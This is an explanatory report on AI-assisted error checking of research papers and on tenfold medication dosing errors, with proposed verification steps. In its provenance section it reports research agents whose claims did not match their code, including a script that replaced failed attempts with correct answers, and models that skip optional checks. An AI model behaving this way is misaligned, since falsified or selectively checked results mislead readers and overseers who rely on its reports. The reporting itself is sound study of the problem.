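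Documents are also usually more reliable than a model's memory. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly on its own and 94% with a correct document. The test contains far more wrong documents than a real search would find. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reused a version in which 89% of the records had an altered document, so a system could gain points by ignoring what it read. Its proposed method beat every other method that read the documents when most of them were wrong. With a Llama model, however, it did worse than simply trusting the documents when at least half of them were right.

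In tests by Yang and colleagues, telling models to compare search results with their prior knowledge cut the adoption of wrong answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also cut accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. If repeating an error and losing a correct answer are equally bad, this prompt is worthwhile only if more than about 30% of the results are wrong (3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 7.8)). A thousandfold error may do much more harm than a lost answer, which would lower that threshold. Telling models to verify conflicts with more searches cut adoption less, to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy.

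An assistant can also report a source's figure without endorsing it. "The municipal document gives 42,000 litres a day" is true even if the document is wrong. The attribution offers less protection once the assistant divides the figure by the population and reports 21 litres per person, or another agent leaves out the words "the municipal document gives". If the assistant flags the figure, the reader sees what the source contains and learns that it may be wrong. In the search and arithmetic experiments by Yang and colleagues, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong result included a warning.

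## How many of the errors that models report are real?

Planted errors work well for measuring recall because the experimenter knows how many there are to find. They work less well for measuring precision, because a flag on an unaltered passage may be a false alarm or may point to a mistake by the document's own author, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. FIND reports that its researchers accepted 69% of GPT-5's suggestions on preprints, while the judges in Zubeldia and colleagues' test called only 3% to 4% of Skepthical's flags clearly false.

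Nobody knows in advance which passages in published papers are wrong, so someone has to judge every flag this way. A large scan can produce far more flags than anyone has time to judge.

### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

The mistake in the black plastic study led to two such scans, according to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025). The Black Spatula Project is an open initiative in which volunteers try different models and prompts, and YesNoError is a proprietary tool. By March 2025 the volunteers had analysed about 500 papers. Heise's *No more calculation errors?* reports that YesNoError had analysed more than 37,000 in two months.

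Both systems extract the contents of a paper, including tables and images, and tell a reasoning model which kinds of error to look for. They may run the model several times on the same paper to look for different errors or to cross-check its answers. Checking a paper costs between 15 cents and a few dollars, according to a passage from Nature reproduced in lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors*.

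The Black Spatula Project was wrong about an error roughly 10% of the time. YesNoError had measured its false alarms on only about 100 mathematical errors, according to another passage from Nature, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025). Mathematical errors are probably among the easiest to confirm, so that measurement is a poor guide to the tool's flags on methods or citations. The Black Spatula Project's 10% may also be too low for ordinary papers. Its volunteers were collecting papers already known to contain errors, and if they measured the rate on those, it would probably be higher on ordinary papers, which contain fewer real errors.

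YesNoError published a list of papers in which it had found errors, most of which people had not yet checked. If it flagged one error for every ten papers and was wrong as often as the Black Spatula Project, the list would contain about 370 false accusations. Steve Newman, who founded the Black Spatula Project, said its biggest bottleneck was finding experts to verify the flags. The project asked volunteers to list their names and expertise in a spreadsheet. YesNoError planned to reward reviewers with cryptocurrency through ResearchHub, an online platform for researchers.

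### GPT-5 on 2,500 AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. One copy of the model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second copy reviewed the list and removed those it classified as false alarms. This left an average of 4.66 reported mistakes per paper, and only 19 papers had none.

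To estimate recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had written or co-written. The checker found 60% of the mistakes.

| Where the mistake appears | Share of flags in published papers | Recall for planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Table or figure | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-reference | 5.3% | 53.8% |

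To estimate precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one flag the checker considered potentially substantive, meaning the mistake might change a result or mislead a typical reader. They divided the papers among themselves, judged all 316 flags, and confirmed 263, for a precision of 83.2%.

The judges had also built the checker, which may have made them a little generous. The sample left out the roughly 73% of papers that had only minor flags or none, where precision could differ. If precision is the same there, the average paper has 3.9 confirmed mistakes, and with a recall of 60% the true number would be about 6.5. But most of these mistakes are small. Of the 316 flags, the judges rated 86 (27%) as substantive mistakes, 177 as minor ones and 53 as false.

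Some false alarms came from unusual notation. One paper defined Z as a set of probabilities, but the checker treated it as something else, probably because other papers use Z differently. Other false alarms came from the software that converted pages into text. The software dropped a square root from one formula, and the checker then reported the formula as wrong.

One of the confirmed mistakes was a magnitude error. A 2018 paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs and reported training on the first 15 million, but the dataset has only about 300,000 pairs. The checker couldn't search the web, so the correct size must have come from its training. This is better evidence about inherited errors than the tenfold errors in the planted tests, because the two wrong figures were consistent with each other. But GPT-5's training data probably included more about AI datasets than about most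 subjects.

The checker also proposed repairs for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers judged 157 of those repairs correct. They state in their abstract that the checker can correctly fix 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but that figure is the share of the 207 proposed repairs that were correct. The share of all 240 mistakes correctly repaired is 65%. A research assistant that silently applied such repairs would replace one mistake with another, or leave it partly uncorrected, about a quarter of the time.

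### Discrepancies in economics articles

A checker has firmer evidence if it can rerun the original calculation. Several economics journals require authors to publish a replication package, which lets others repeat their calculations. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on 4,452 of these packages from five leading journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

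A discrepancy here is a mismatch between a published finding and the workflow's attempt to reproduce it. The article may still be correct. Its authors may have uploaded a different version of the data, newer statistical software may give slightly different results, or the model may have run the code incorrectly. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, and write that the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles.

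The 78% is also the share of articles with at least one mismatch, not the share of numbers that are mismatched. Suppose each article reports 200 numbers, and every number has the same independent chance of a mismatch. A 0.75% chance per number would put at least one mismatch in 78% of the articles. A reader who took the 78% to mean that most economics results are wrong would be far off.

The workflow also tested how sensitive the results were to small changes in the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of observation changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Such sensitivity can reveal a fragile result, but it isn't an error. An estimate close to zero can double after a trivial change.

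Rerunning the code would expose a decimal point misplaced when the program's output was transferred to the printed table, but not a unit error already in the data, because the code would reproduce the published result exactly.

(Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, and the counts are provisional because the computing is still going on, especially for appendices.)

### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

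In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He wrote on X that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000, and that most of the errors were still uncorrected.

The computer scientist Greg Durrett (2026) explains in *In defense of astrophysics* that the audit screened most of the 50,000 papers for problems such as copied text, retractions, leftover chatbot phrases and forgotten "TODO" notes, and found very little wrong. The 872 errors came from a closer examination of just 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 added later.

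Dividing the 872 flagged errors by 50,000 gives fewer than two per 100 papers, while dividing them by 659 gives 132. A research assistant that took 872 and 50,000 from the post would get a rate about 76 times too low. Neither rate describes astrophysics as a whole, because the project started with the most cited papers and nobody has established how many of the flags are right.

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few flags on papers he knew. The first flag concerned a 2015 paper about how the chemical composition of galaxies changes with their mass and over time. It said the paper's simulations agreed with observations only because the paper mixed different calibration methods. Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say the simulations matched the observations, but he thought evidence supported the claim and didn't consider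 it an error. He found the model's proposed correction barely readable, and it relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the 2015 claim, since he is an author of one of the papers that the site listed as critical of it.

Durrett also examined the fourth flag, a claim that a 2018 method for simulating supernovae doesn't conserve momentum exactly, although its authors said it did. He concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the model's own mistakes and that experts could spot them quickly.

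Torrey's examples cast serious doubt on the word "major", but they can't be used to estimate the list's precision, because he looked at only a few flags and chose them because he knew the papers. If specialists judged 100 flags drawn at random, they could estimate the precision to within about 10 percentage points. That would be a lot of work, though much less than judging all 872.

### Better results in mathematics

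Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, got much better results. He used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas of research. It flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was a paper he had co-written in 2023, where the mistake was in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a checker whose reports were right only 60% of the time would still get five out of five in about one trial in 13.

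The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a larger study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). It used GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from preprints and search for explicit counterexamples, then sorted the papers by severity after a verification step.

| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
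| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The model found counterexamples in 64% of the earlier papers and major errors in 6%, and a report could truthfully give either figure. A similar breakdown would make the Astrophysics list and the 78% in economics easier to interpret.

The number of papers with major errors fell from 39 in the first group to two in the second. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. A model may also have more trouble finding errors in arguments that another model wrote. If authors remove more of their errors before posting, the precision of later checks will fall.

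When a model disagrees with a published answer, the error may also be in the published source. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. In most cases, the grading, the reference solution or the question was at fault. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Models are strongest on closed problems with definite answers like these, so the result doesn't show that the astrophysics flags were correct. But it is a reason to check a model's objection before dismissing it.

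### Are unit and magnitude errors easier to settle?

A reported factor-of-ten error is usually easier to check than a reported error in method, if the document contains the necessary numbers. Anyone can redo the multiplication in the black plastic study, and its lead author conceded the mistake. Checking the error reported in the galaxy paper required a specialist who knew which calibrations astronomers trust, and even then the dispute was about whether "match" was too strong a word.

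Checking a flag takes longer if it depends on outside knowledge. To confirm the hundredfold error in the dataset's size, the reviewer needed to know the true size. For Cerrillos, only a second document showed that cubic metres fitted. Such sources also have to be reliable, because a wrong value in a database could make a correct figure in a paper look like an error. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents are proving good at finding faults in reference databases as well as in decades-old papers.

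File conversion can probably cause false alarms about magnitude too. Software that loses a square root when it converts a page can also lose a decimal point, and the checker would then report a tenfold error that isn't in the paper. A reader can dismiss such a false alarm in seconds by checking the original page. The Black Spatula Project suggests using papers' original LaTeX files where possible, because converting PDFs can garble formulas.

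People can agree that a number is wrong and still disagree about whether the error matters, as they did over the black plastic study. Of the 263 mistakes confirmed in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the checker called 76 substantive and the researchers 86, but only 62 were called substantive by both. The researchers also sometimes disagreed with one another.

### The cost of a false accusation

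At a precision of 83%, Bianchi and colleagues' checker would raise an average of 0.78 false flags per paper. If these fell at random, about 54% of papers would have at least one. Publishing every flag under the authors' names would therefore accuse them of at least one mistake they didn't make in more than 1,300 of the 2,500 papers, even though most of the flags were right.

Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* notes that some researchers worry about this damage to reputations. An author can answer a false flag, but many people who saw the accusation will never see the answer. The wording of the flag also matters, because readers can check "The text gives 42,000, but 7,000 × 60 is 420,000" for themselves but have to take "major error" on trust.

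*Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public audit of biomedical papers, omits authors' names from its table and search index for randomly sampled papers to discourage people from targeting individuals. This gives limited protection if a reader can identify the paper and look up the names. The audit also invites requests for adjudication, which is sensible because the model reads only the main text and an author may have answered its objection in a supplement.

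Even a correct flag takes time to check. GPT-5 raised about 11,650 flags on the 2,500 AI papers, at a cost of under 50 cents per paper. If each flag took ten minutes to check, one person would need more than 1,900 hours to check them all, about a year of full-time work. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because language models let readers produce them faster than he could check them.

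## What has medicine learned about tenfold and thousandfold dosing errors?

A dose ten times too high can kill a patient, so hospitals are less free to skip checks than publishers, who can decide that checking every flag on a paper takes too long. Hospital staff also report errors, including those they catch in time, so researchers know a good deal about how wrong doses arise and who stops them.

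### How a dose becomes ten times too large

Many tenfold errors begin with a decimal point or a zero. The table lists some ways of writing doses that staff misread and the rules meant to prevent these misreadings. Most of the examples come from Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012), an article on a hospital safety website, and its follow-up, *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021). Therapeutic Research Center's *Keeping Pediatric Patients Safe* gives the same advice about zeros.

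| Written | Read as | Size of the error | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg | 10 mg | 10 times | Never put a zero after the decimal point |
| .1 mg | 1 mg | 10 times | Always put a zero before it |
| 100U | 1000 | 10 times | Write "units" in full |
| propranolol10mg | propranolol 110 mg | 11 times | Leave a space after the drug's name |
| 5 µg | 5 mg | 1,000 times | Write "mcg" for micrograms |
| 33 (pounds) | 33 kilograms | 2.2 times | Record weights only in kilograms |

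Staff can also get a dose wrong without misreading anything. A nurse who needs 10 milligrams from a vial containing 10 milligrams per millilitre may draw up 10 millilitres, which contains 100 milligrams. On many infusion pumps, the keys for zero, the decimal point and "enter" are close enough for one finger to press two at once.

US poison centres count confused units separately from other errors. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* lists 289,699 medication errors that year, of which 10,391 (3.6%) involved confused units. Children aged five or under accounted for 57.5% of the unit cases. Not all the unit errors were magnitude errors, since giving a tablespoon instead of a teaspoon only triples the dose.

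Children are at particular risk because doctors usually calculate their doses from their weight, and someone then has to convert milligrams into millilitres of liquid. Staff also have less sense of what a normal dose is for a child. Daniel Hawcutt, a pharmacologist at Alder Hey Children's Hospital, explains in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* that every doctor knows an adult takes 1 gram of paracetamol, but no single figure works for children.

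The physical size of an overdose is also a weaker clue in children. *Are pediatric drug errors occurring in your ED* gives the example of an adult prescribed ten times too much epinephrine, whose nurse might become suspicious on opening the second or third vial. The EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center's *Key Points on Medication Errors* points out that a small child's whole overdose may fit into one syringe.

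### Reports from Toronto and Wales

Two studies have counted tenfold errors in children. One, summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, reviewed five years of voluntary reports at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales* (Tse and Tuthill, 2020) used two years of monthly reports from paediatricians and hospital pharmacists across Wales.

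| | Toronto hospital, five years | Wales, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold errors reported | 252 | 50 |
| Caught before reaching the child | 123 (49%) | 30 (60%) |
| Cases with harm | 22 | 5 |
| Doses too low | almost 30% | 14% |
| Drugs involved | morphine most often | 37 different drugs |

In Toronto, pharmacists and nurses caught most of the errors that didn't reach a child. Doctors, patients and families caught a few. All five children harmed in Wales recovered, though one needed intensive care.

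These reports probably miss many errors. The Toronto hospital reported about 50 a year, twice as many as all of Wales. A specialist hospital may well make more such errors because it gives more high-risk drugs, but reporting habits probably differ too. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a simulation of paediatric emergencies in which cameras recorded 52 errors, and the clinicians later identified only two.

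The reported shares of errors caught in time are probably too high, because errors that nobody notices are never counted. *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, by Vázquez-Cornejo, Morales-Ríos and colleagues, found that staff at a Mexican hospital intercepted only 3.7% of prescription errors, and that 94.8% of the wrong doses passed on to later stages of treatment. Those figures cover dosing errors of every size, and larger ones may be easier to catch.

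Some of these numbers changed when they were retold. In 2012 Patient Safety Solutions wrote that staff in Toronto had intercepted the "vast majority" of the tenfold errors, but its 2021 article puts the number intercepted at 123, slightly less than half. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives the Welsh rate as 4.6 errors per 100,000 children a year and adds that almost a quarter cause harm. But that rate includes errors caught in time. Harm occurred in a quarter of the 20 cases that reached a child, and in a tenth of all 50.

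### An overdose that passed seven checks

*Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), reconstructs one tenfold error. In March 2020, a four-year-old girl who weighed 15.2 kilograms needed 100 units per kilogram of dalteparin, a blood thinner, twice a day. Her doctor correctly calculated a dose of 1,520 units and rounded it to 1,500. But the hospital's prescribing software showed him a list of products for adults, and when he chose one, it filled in a dose of 15,000 units. He meant to change this to 1,500 but didn't. He also added the comment "as per discussion with haematology", because the blood specialists had helped plan the treatment.

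A pharmacist thought the dose looked high and checked it in the national formulary for children, which lists recommended doses. She noted the "15" but didn't realise that the prescription said 15,000 rather than 1,500. Several nurses also questioned the dose, and one called it "whacking". Some consulted the formulary and saw that it was out of range. They gave it anyway, because the comment suggested that haematologists had approved it and the pharmacy had already checked it. The girl received five overdoses in one weekend, and a scan then showed a new bleed in her brain.

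HSIB's adviser counted seven successive checks, all against the same electronic record. The nurse who found the error had noticed that the girl's box of dalteparin had a purple banner instead of the usual orange one. She also knew the girl had vomited blood. During her break she calculated the correct dose from the formulary and saw that the girl's dose was ten times too high. The adviser thinks the nurse succeeded partly because she noticed these clues before she read the comment about haematology.

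The adviser also distinguishes checking that a syringe matches the prescription from checking that the prescription is right. Most of the nurses' effort went into the first check. A research assistant does the same kind of check when it compares its text with the cited document.

### Clearer notation and fewer calculations

Notation rules are easy to adopt and prevent some errors. In the girl's notes, for example, a doctor's handwritten entry from the Sunday ward round could be read as either "100U/kg" or "1000/kg", so a reader checking the dose might have thought the entry supported the overdose. But notation rules only prevent misreadings, and the main error in this case was a legible 15,000 that the software had supplied.

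Hospitals can also spare staff the calculation. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* reports a randomised trial of a dose-calculating app in simulated resuscitations of children. All 20 doses prepared with the app were correct, whereas 14 of the 20 prepared by conventional methods involved errors. One overdose was about 52 times the prescribed dose. Two of the 14 miscalculated doses came out right by chance, so a checker who looked only at the final dose would have missed the errors.

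A simpler aid, a book of doses already calculated for each weight, had a more selective effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Weight Based Dosing in Children* (2017) describes a simulation by Larose and colleagues in which some trainee doctors used the book and others used a card with doses in milligrams per kilogram. The book didn't reduce errors overall, but it was associated with a much lower risk of tenfold errors in drugs given as a single injection. Counting all errors together would have hidden this benefit.

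### Soft limits, hard limits and ignored alerts

Prescribing software and infusion pumps can compare each dose with a stored range. If a dose exceeds a soft limit, the user gets an alert but can override it. If it exceeds a hard limit, the user must change the dose before continuing.

Either kind could have stopped the dalteparin overdose. For a child of 15.2 kilograms, 15,000 units is 987 units per kilogram, almost ten times the recommended dose. But the hospital had apparently not set up an alert for dalteparin, and nobody had entered the girl's weight in the software. Other hospitals had similar gaps. In a 2019 study that The Pharmaceutical Journal describes, researchers tested seven prescribing systems at 22 NHS hospital trusts by trying to enter incorrect orders for children. The systems accepted 90.7% of the orders without an alert that identified the problem.

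Alerts also fail when staff override them. In Toronto, overridden alerts on pumps and other delivery devices frequently contributed to tenfold errors. Staff can't override a hard limit, but it can block a dose that a patient needs. Very sick children sometimes receive doses outside the formulary's range, as the nurses in the dalteparin case knew, and a hard limit has to allow for those doses.

For some drugs, the range of correct doses is too wide for a hard limit to help much. Patient Safety Solutions gives the example of insulin, where one patient may need a few units and another more than 100. If a patient who needs 5 units gets an order for 50, a limit that allows 100 won't stop it. A soft limit based on the patient's previous doses might catch the error, but it would also trigger more alerts when clinicians change a dose deliberately.

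Testing the limits before staff rely on them can reduce unnecessary alerts without missing dangerous doses. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how a neonatal intensive care unit prepared for new pumps. The researchers studied 21 error reports and identified a mechanism in 11. Six of these were decimal errors, five of which made an infusion ten times too fast. For instance, someone programmed a pump to give 0.3 millilitres of norepinephrine an hour instead of 0.03. The researchers then tested the limits by simulating programming errors based on such mechanisms.

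A limit per kilogram is only as reliable as the recorded weight. Suppose a clerk enters a 33-pound child's weight as 33 kilograms. At 100 units per kilogram, the software calculates 3,300 units of dalteparin, which matches the formulary but is about 2.2 times the correct dose. Every other dose calculated from that weight will be wrong by the same factor. Medical Xpress (2009) reports that staff mistook pounds for kilograms and gave a patient overdoses of three heart drugs, causing cardiac arrest. To find the error, the software would have to compare the weight with the child's age or earlier weights, as growthcleanr does with growth records.

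### Do two nurses catch more errors than one?

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. In an independent double check, the nurses work separately and don't share information. In a primed check, they work together or the first nurse suggests what the second should find, for example by saying that the dose is high but the pharmacy has approved it.

The evidence for double checking is mixed. In a randomised simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of nurses identified more errors than nurses working alone. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, ten of them observational. According to NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019), only seven of the 13 tested whether double checking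 was associated with fewer errors, and only three were of good quality.

According to NursingCenter's summary, double checks were better than single checks at catching a wrong vial. They also caught more errors in weight-based doses, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The benefit may have been clearer for vials because a second nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to redo the calculation to spot a wrong dose.

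*Double checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, 2021) reports on a study in which researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Primed double checks were very common, but errors were no less frequent or severe with them than with single checks. Nurses may have been more careful to double-check risky drugs, which could hide some benefit, but the result gives little support for primed double-checking.

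Staff may also skip parts of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, and only 48% checked the dosage. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons for incomplete checks. On the ward that gave the dalteparin, two nurses on a shift couldn't both be in the medicines room because someone had to watch the patients.

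Pharmacists often do a different kind of check. In *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, pharmacists in Saudi Arabia most often described finding dosing errors by recalculating the dose from the child's weight and comparing it with a reference range. This check can expose a wrong prescription even when every later record agrees with it.

### Language models as prescription checkers

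Language models can take over some of this checking. Pais and colleagues reported in 2024 that a system built on language models had reduced errors in the written directions that an online pharmacy gave its customers. Researchers have since tested models on prescriptions, patient records and medical notes, but their studies provide little evidence about tenfold errors.

In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models with 27 hospital pharmacists in China. On questions with one correct option, Grok 4 answered 94.1% correctly and the most senior pharmacists 90.2%. Models and pharmacists both did much worse when they had to find and explain the problem in a prescription themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.431 out of 1 on this task, and the most senior pharmacists scored 0.322.

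The pharmacists had two hours for 100 questions and couldn't consult references, a serious handicap in a job that normally involves looking up doses. The test also groups dose, frequency and length of treatment in one category, and unclear notation for doses and units in another, so its results don't show how often a model would notice a misplaced decimal point.

A test on real patients gave worse results. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients. A clinician judged that 206 had a problem with their medication, and the model flagged all 206. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients judged to have no problem. But it both identified every problem and proposed the right response for only 71 of the 206 patients, or 34%. The paper's overall figure of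 46.9% is higher because it includes the 59 patients whom the model correctly left unflagged.

The perfect recall may be an overestimate, because the clinician saw the model's answers while judging each case. The model's precision would also be lower in routine use, since the researchers had selected many patients with likely problems. If only one patient in ten had a problem and the model performed equally well, about 60% of the patients it flagged would not have one.

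Some of the model failures that Normand and colleagues recorded involved doses, though they have no separate category for dosing errors. One patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 and 1.25 milligrams together because no single tablet contains the intended 3.75. The model treated the second prescription as a duplicate and advised stopping it, which would have cut a correct dose by a third. In 11 patients it applied thresholds that contradicted British guidelines. It had no access to the formulary or the guidelines, so it relied on memory for ranges that a pharmacist would look up. But factual errors of all kinds made up only 14% of its failures, and most of the others came from misjudging the patient's circumstances.

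Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, gave models notes that contained either one planted error or none. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 classified 66.9% of the notes correctly, while guessing would average 50%. After a model repeatedly revised the prompt by reviewing mistakes on other notes, GPT-5 reached 78.5%. Two doctors had scored 71.6% and 79.6%. These figures combine diagnostic and treatment errors, so they don't show what share of dosing errors was caught either.

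### Figures without a safe range

A hospital's best protection against a wrong dose is an already established range of correct doses. The formulary listed 100 units of dalteparin per kilogram, so anyone who knew the girl's weight could work out that 15,000 units was too much. A hospital can also set a limit for each drug once and use it to check thousands of prescriptions.

Most figures that a research assistant cites have no reference like a formulary, which lists a drug's normal dose range. The assistant may need a new estimate for nearly every figure it checks, such as the water consumption of Cerrillos or the number of pairs in a dataset. The range of that estimate will often be much wider than a drug's, so a tenfold error may fall inside it. The assistant also can't require its sources to give weights in kilograms or write "units" in full.

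Some figures do have fairly stable ranges, including body weight, household electricity use and daily water use per person. An assistant could store limits for these as a hospital does for drugs. A limit on water use per person would have flagged the Cerrillos figure.

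## Which arrangement of checks would stop an error before it spreads?

Hao suspected the Cerrillos figure before publication and the error still reached print, so someone has to follow up on a suspicion once it is raised. The assistant also needs a rule for what to write if the doubt remains. The table applies one possible sequence of steps to that figure.

| Step | Applied to the Cerrillos figure |
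|---|---|
| 1. Record the number with its unit, period and source passage | 5,097,946.72; no unit in the table; 2019; a copy of the page |
| 2. Check the units | The calculation stops because a unit is missing |
| 3. Check plausibility | In litres, 0.16 per person per day; in cubic metres, the equivalent of 159 litres |
| 4. Find a second source that doesn't derive from the first | A local government document gives the whole system's consumption in cubic metres |
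| 5. Use, qualify or drop the figure | Use it, in cubic metres |
| 6. Show the reader any remaining doubt | "The utility's table gives no unit. We read it as cubic metres because litres would be too little to drink." |
| 7. If the figure is corrected later, notify its users | Tell the interviewer, the reviewers and anyone who calculated with it |

The record comes first because every later step uses it. An assistant can check the units and plausibility of every figure because this takes little or no searching. A second source takes longer to find, so the assistant might look for one only if an earlier step flagged the figure or a conclusion depends on it.

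### Recording where each number came from

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues about a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. The agents also kept a ledger that gave the output file behind each of 1.92 million numbers, about 2,050 per study. Other agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

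The saved files could still be wrong. The agents also ran a journal, and its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and found that each one's claims didn't match its code. One script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Checking that study's numbers against its output would have revealed no mismatch, and neither would checking Hao's endnote against the utility's reply.

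A record also has to identify the right source, not just one that contains the same number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers in papers written by research agents and found 53 results that the agents' files didn't support. For 47 of these, the number appeared in the files but belonged to something else. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the size of a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results.

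Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correctly sourced. It ignores whole numbers, because most of them are counts or years, so it would skip 42,000. Since files often store 8.04% as 0.0804, it also lets a percentage match either the stored value or 100 times that value. It could therefore certify "0.0804%" when the correct figure is 8.04%, a hundredfold error.

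A research assistant should record the unit printed in the source separately from any unit it has inferred. In a shared field, a guess of "litres" will later look like the source's own unit. Separate fields also make omissions visible, because a program can find an empty source-unit field without understanding the paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), several AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no system found were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted.

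A separate recorder may keep this record better than the assistant would. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant with a provenance recorder that monitors the run and writes the record, so the agent can't omit an entry or edit one afterwards. Such a record can prove which page the assistant opened, but a model probably still has to identify what the number on that page measures.

### Checks that always run

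Models often skip checks when they can choose whether to do them. Claude Code, for example, never downloaded the papers cited in the astrophysics preprints and missed most of the planted citation errors. Similarly, the editor of the agents' journal looked at the three submissions' code only because the usual referees had stopped working during a credit outage.

Cost is a weak reason to make the cheap checks optional. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, less than four cents each. The referees mostly reviewed text alone, and their results show a limit of cheap checking. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. When a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the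 paper's headline conclusion. The equivalent check for a research assistant is to recompute a flagged product, which costs almost nothing.

Human reviewers don't check everything either. In *GhostCite*'s (2026) survey of 30 reviewers, 76.7% said they didn't thoroughly check references. Some conferences now run automatic reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI produced all the AI reviews for its 2026 pilot in less than 24 hours, using a model with coding and search tools. In an optional survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated these reviews above human ones on measures including technical accuracy. The pilot shows that a conference can run the same checks on a large number of papers, but the survey can't show how many errors the reviews found.

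### All figures or only the important ones

Checking only the figures behind a report's conclusions saves time, but it can give a misleading impression of the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark whose official judge, a language model, applied only about 2.4 traceability tests per paper and so checked just a few headline numbers. Papers by Claude Opus 5.5 failed 14% of those tests. Their own program checked every number and could certify only 14% of those in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. They suspect that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the others, but they would need more hand-labelled examples to confirm this.

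A minor figure can also become important later. A town's water use might be background in one article and the denominator of a startling ratio in the next. A sensible compromise would be to record every figure and check its units and plausibility, but search for a second source only if the figure is flagged or a conclusion depends on it. If each calculated number is recorded with its inputs, researchers can see which figures a conclusion depends on. The Cerrillos ratio, for example, depends on both the 169 litres a second and the residents' consumption, so both would need a second source.

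### How many flags two checks leave

Suppose 10 of 1,000 figures are wrong, and a checker finds 90% of the wrong figures and flags 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 9 wrong figures and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 correct ones, or about 59 in all. About 15% of those flags are real errors. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need almost ten hours to review them.

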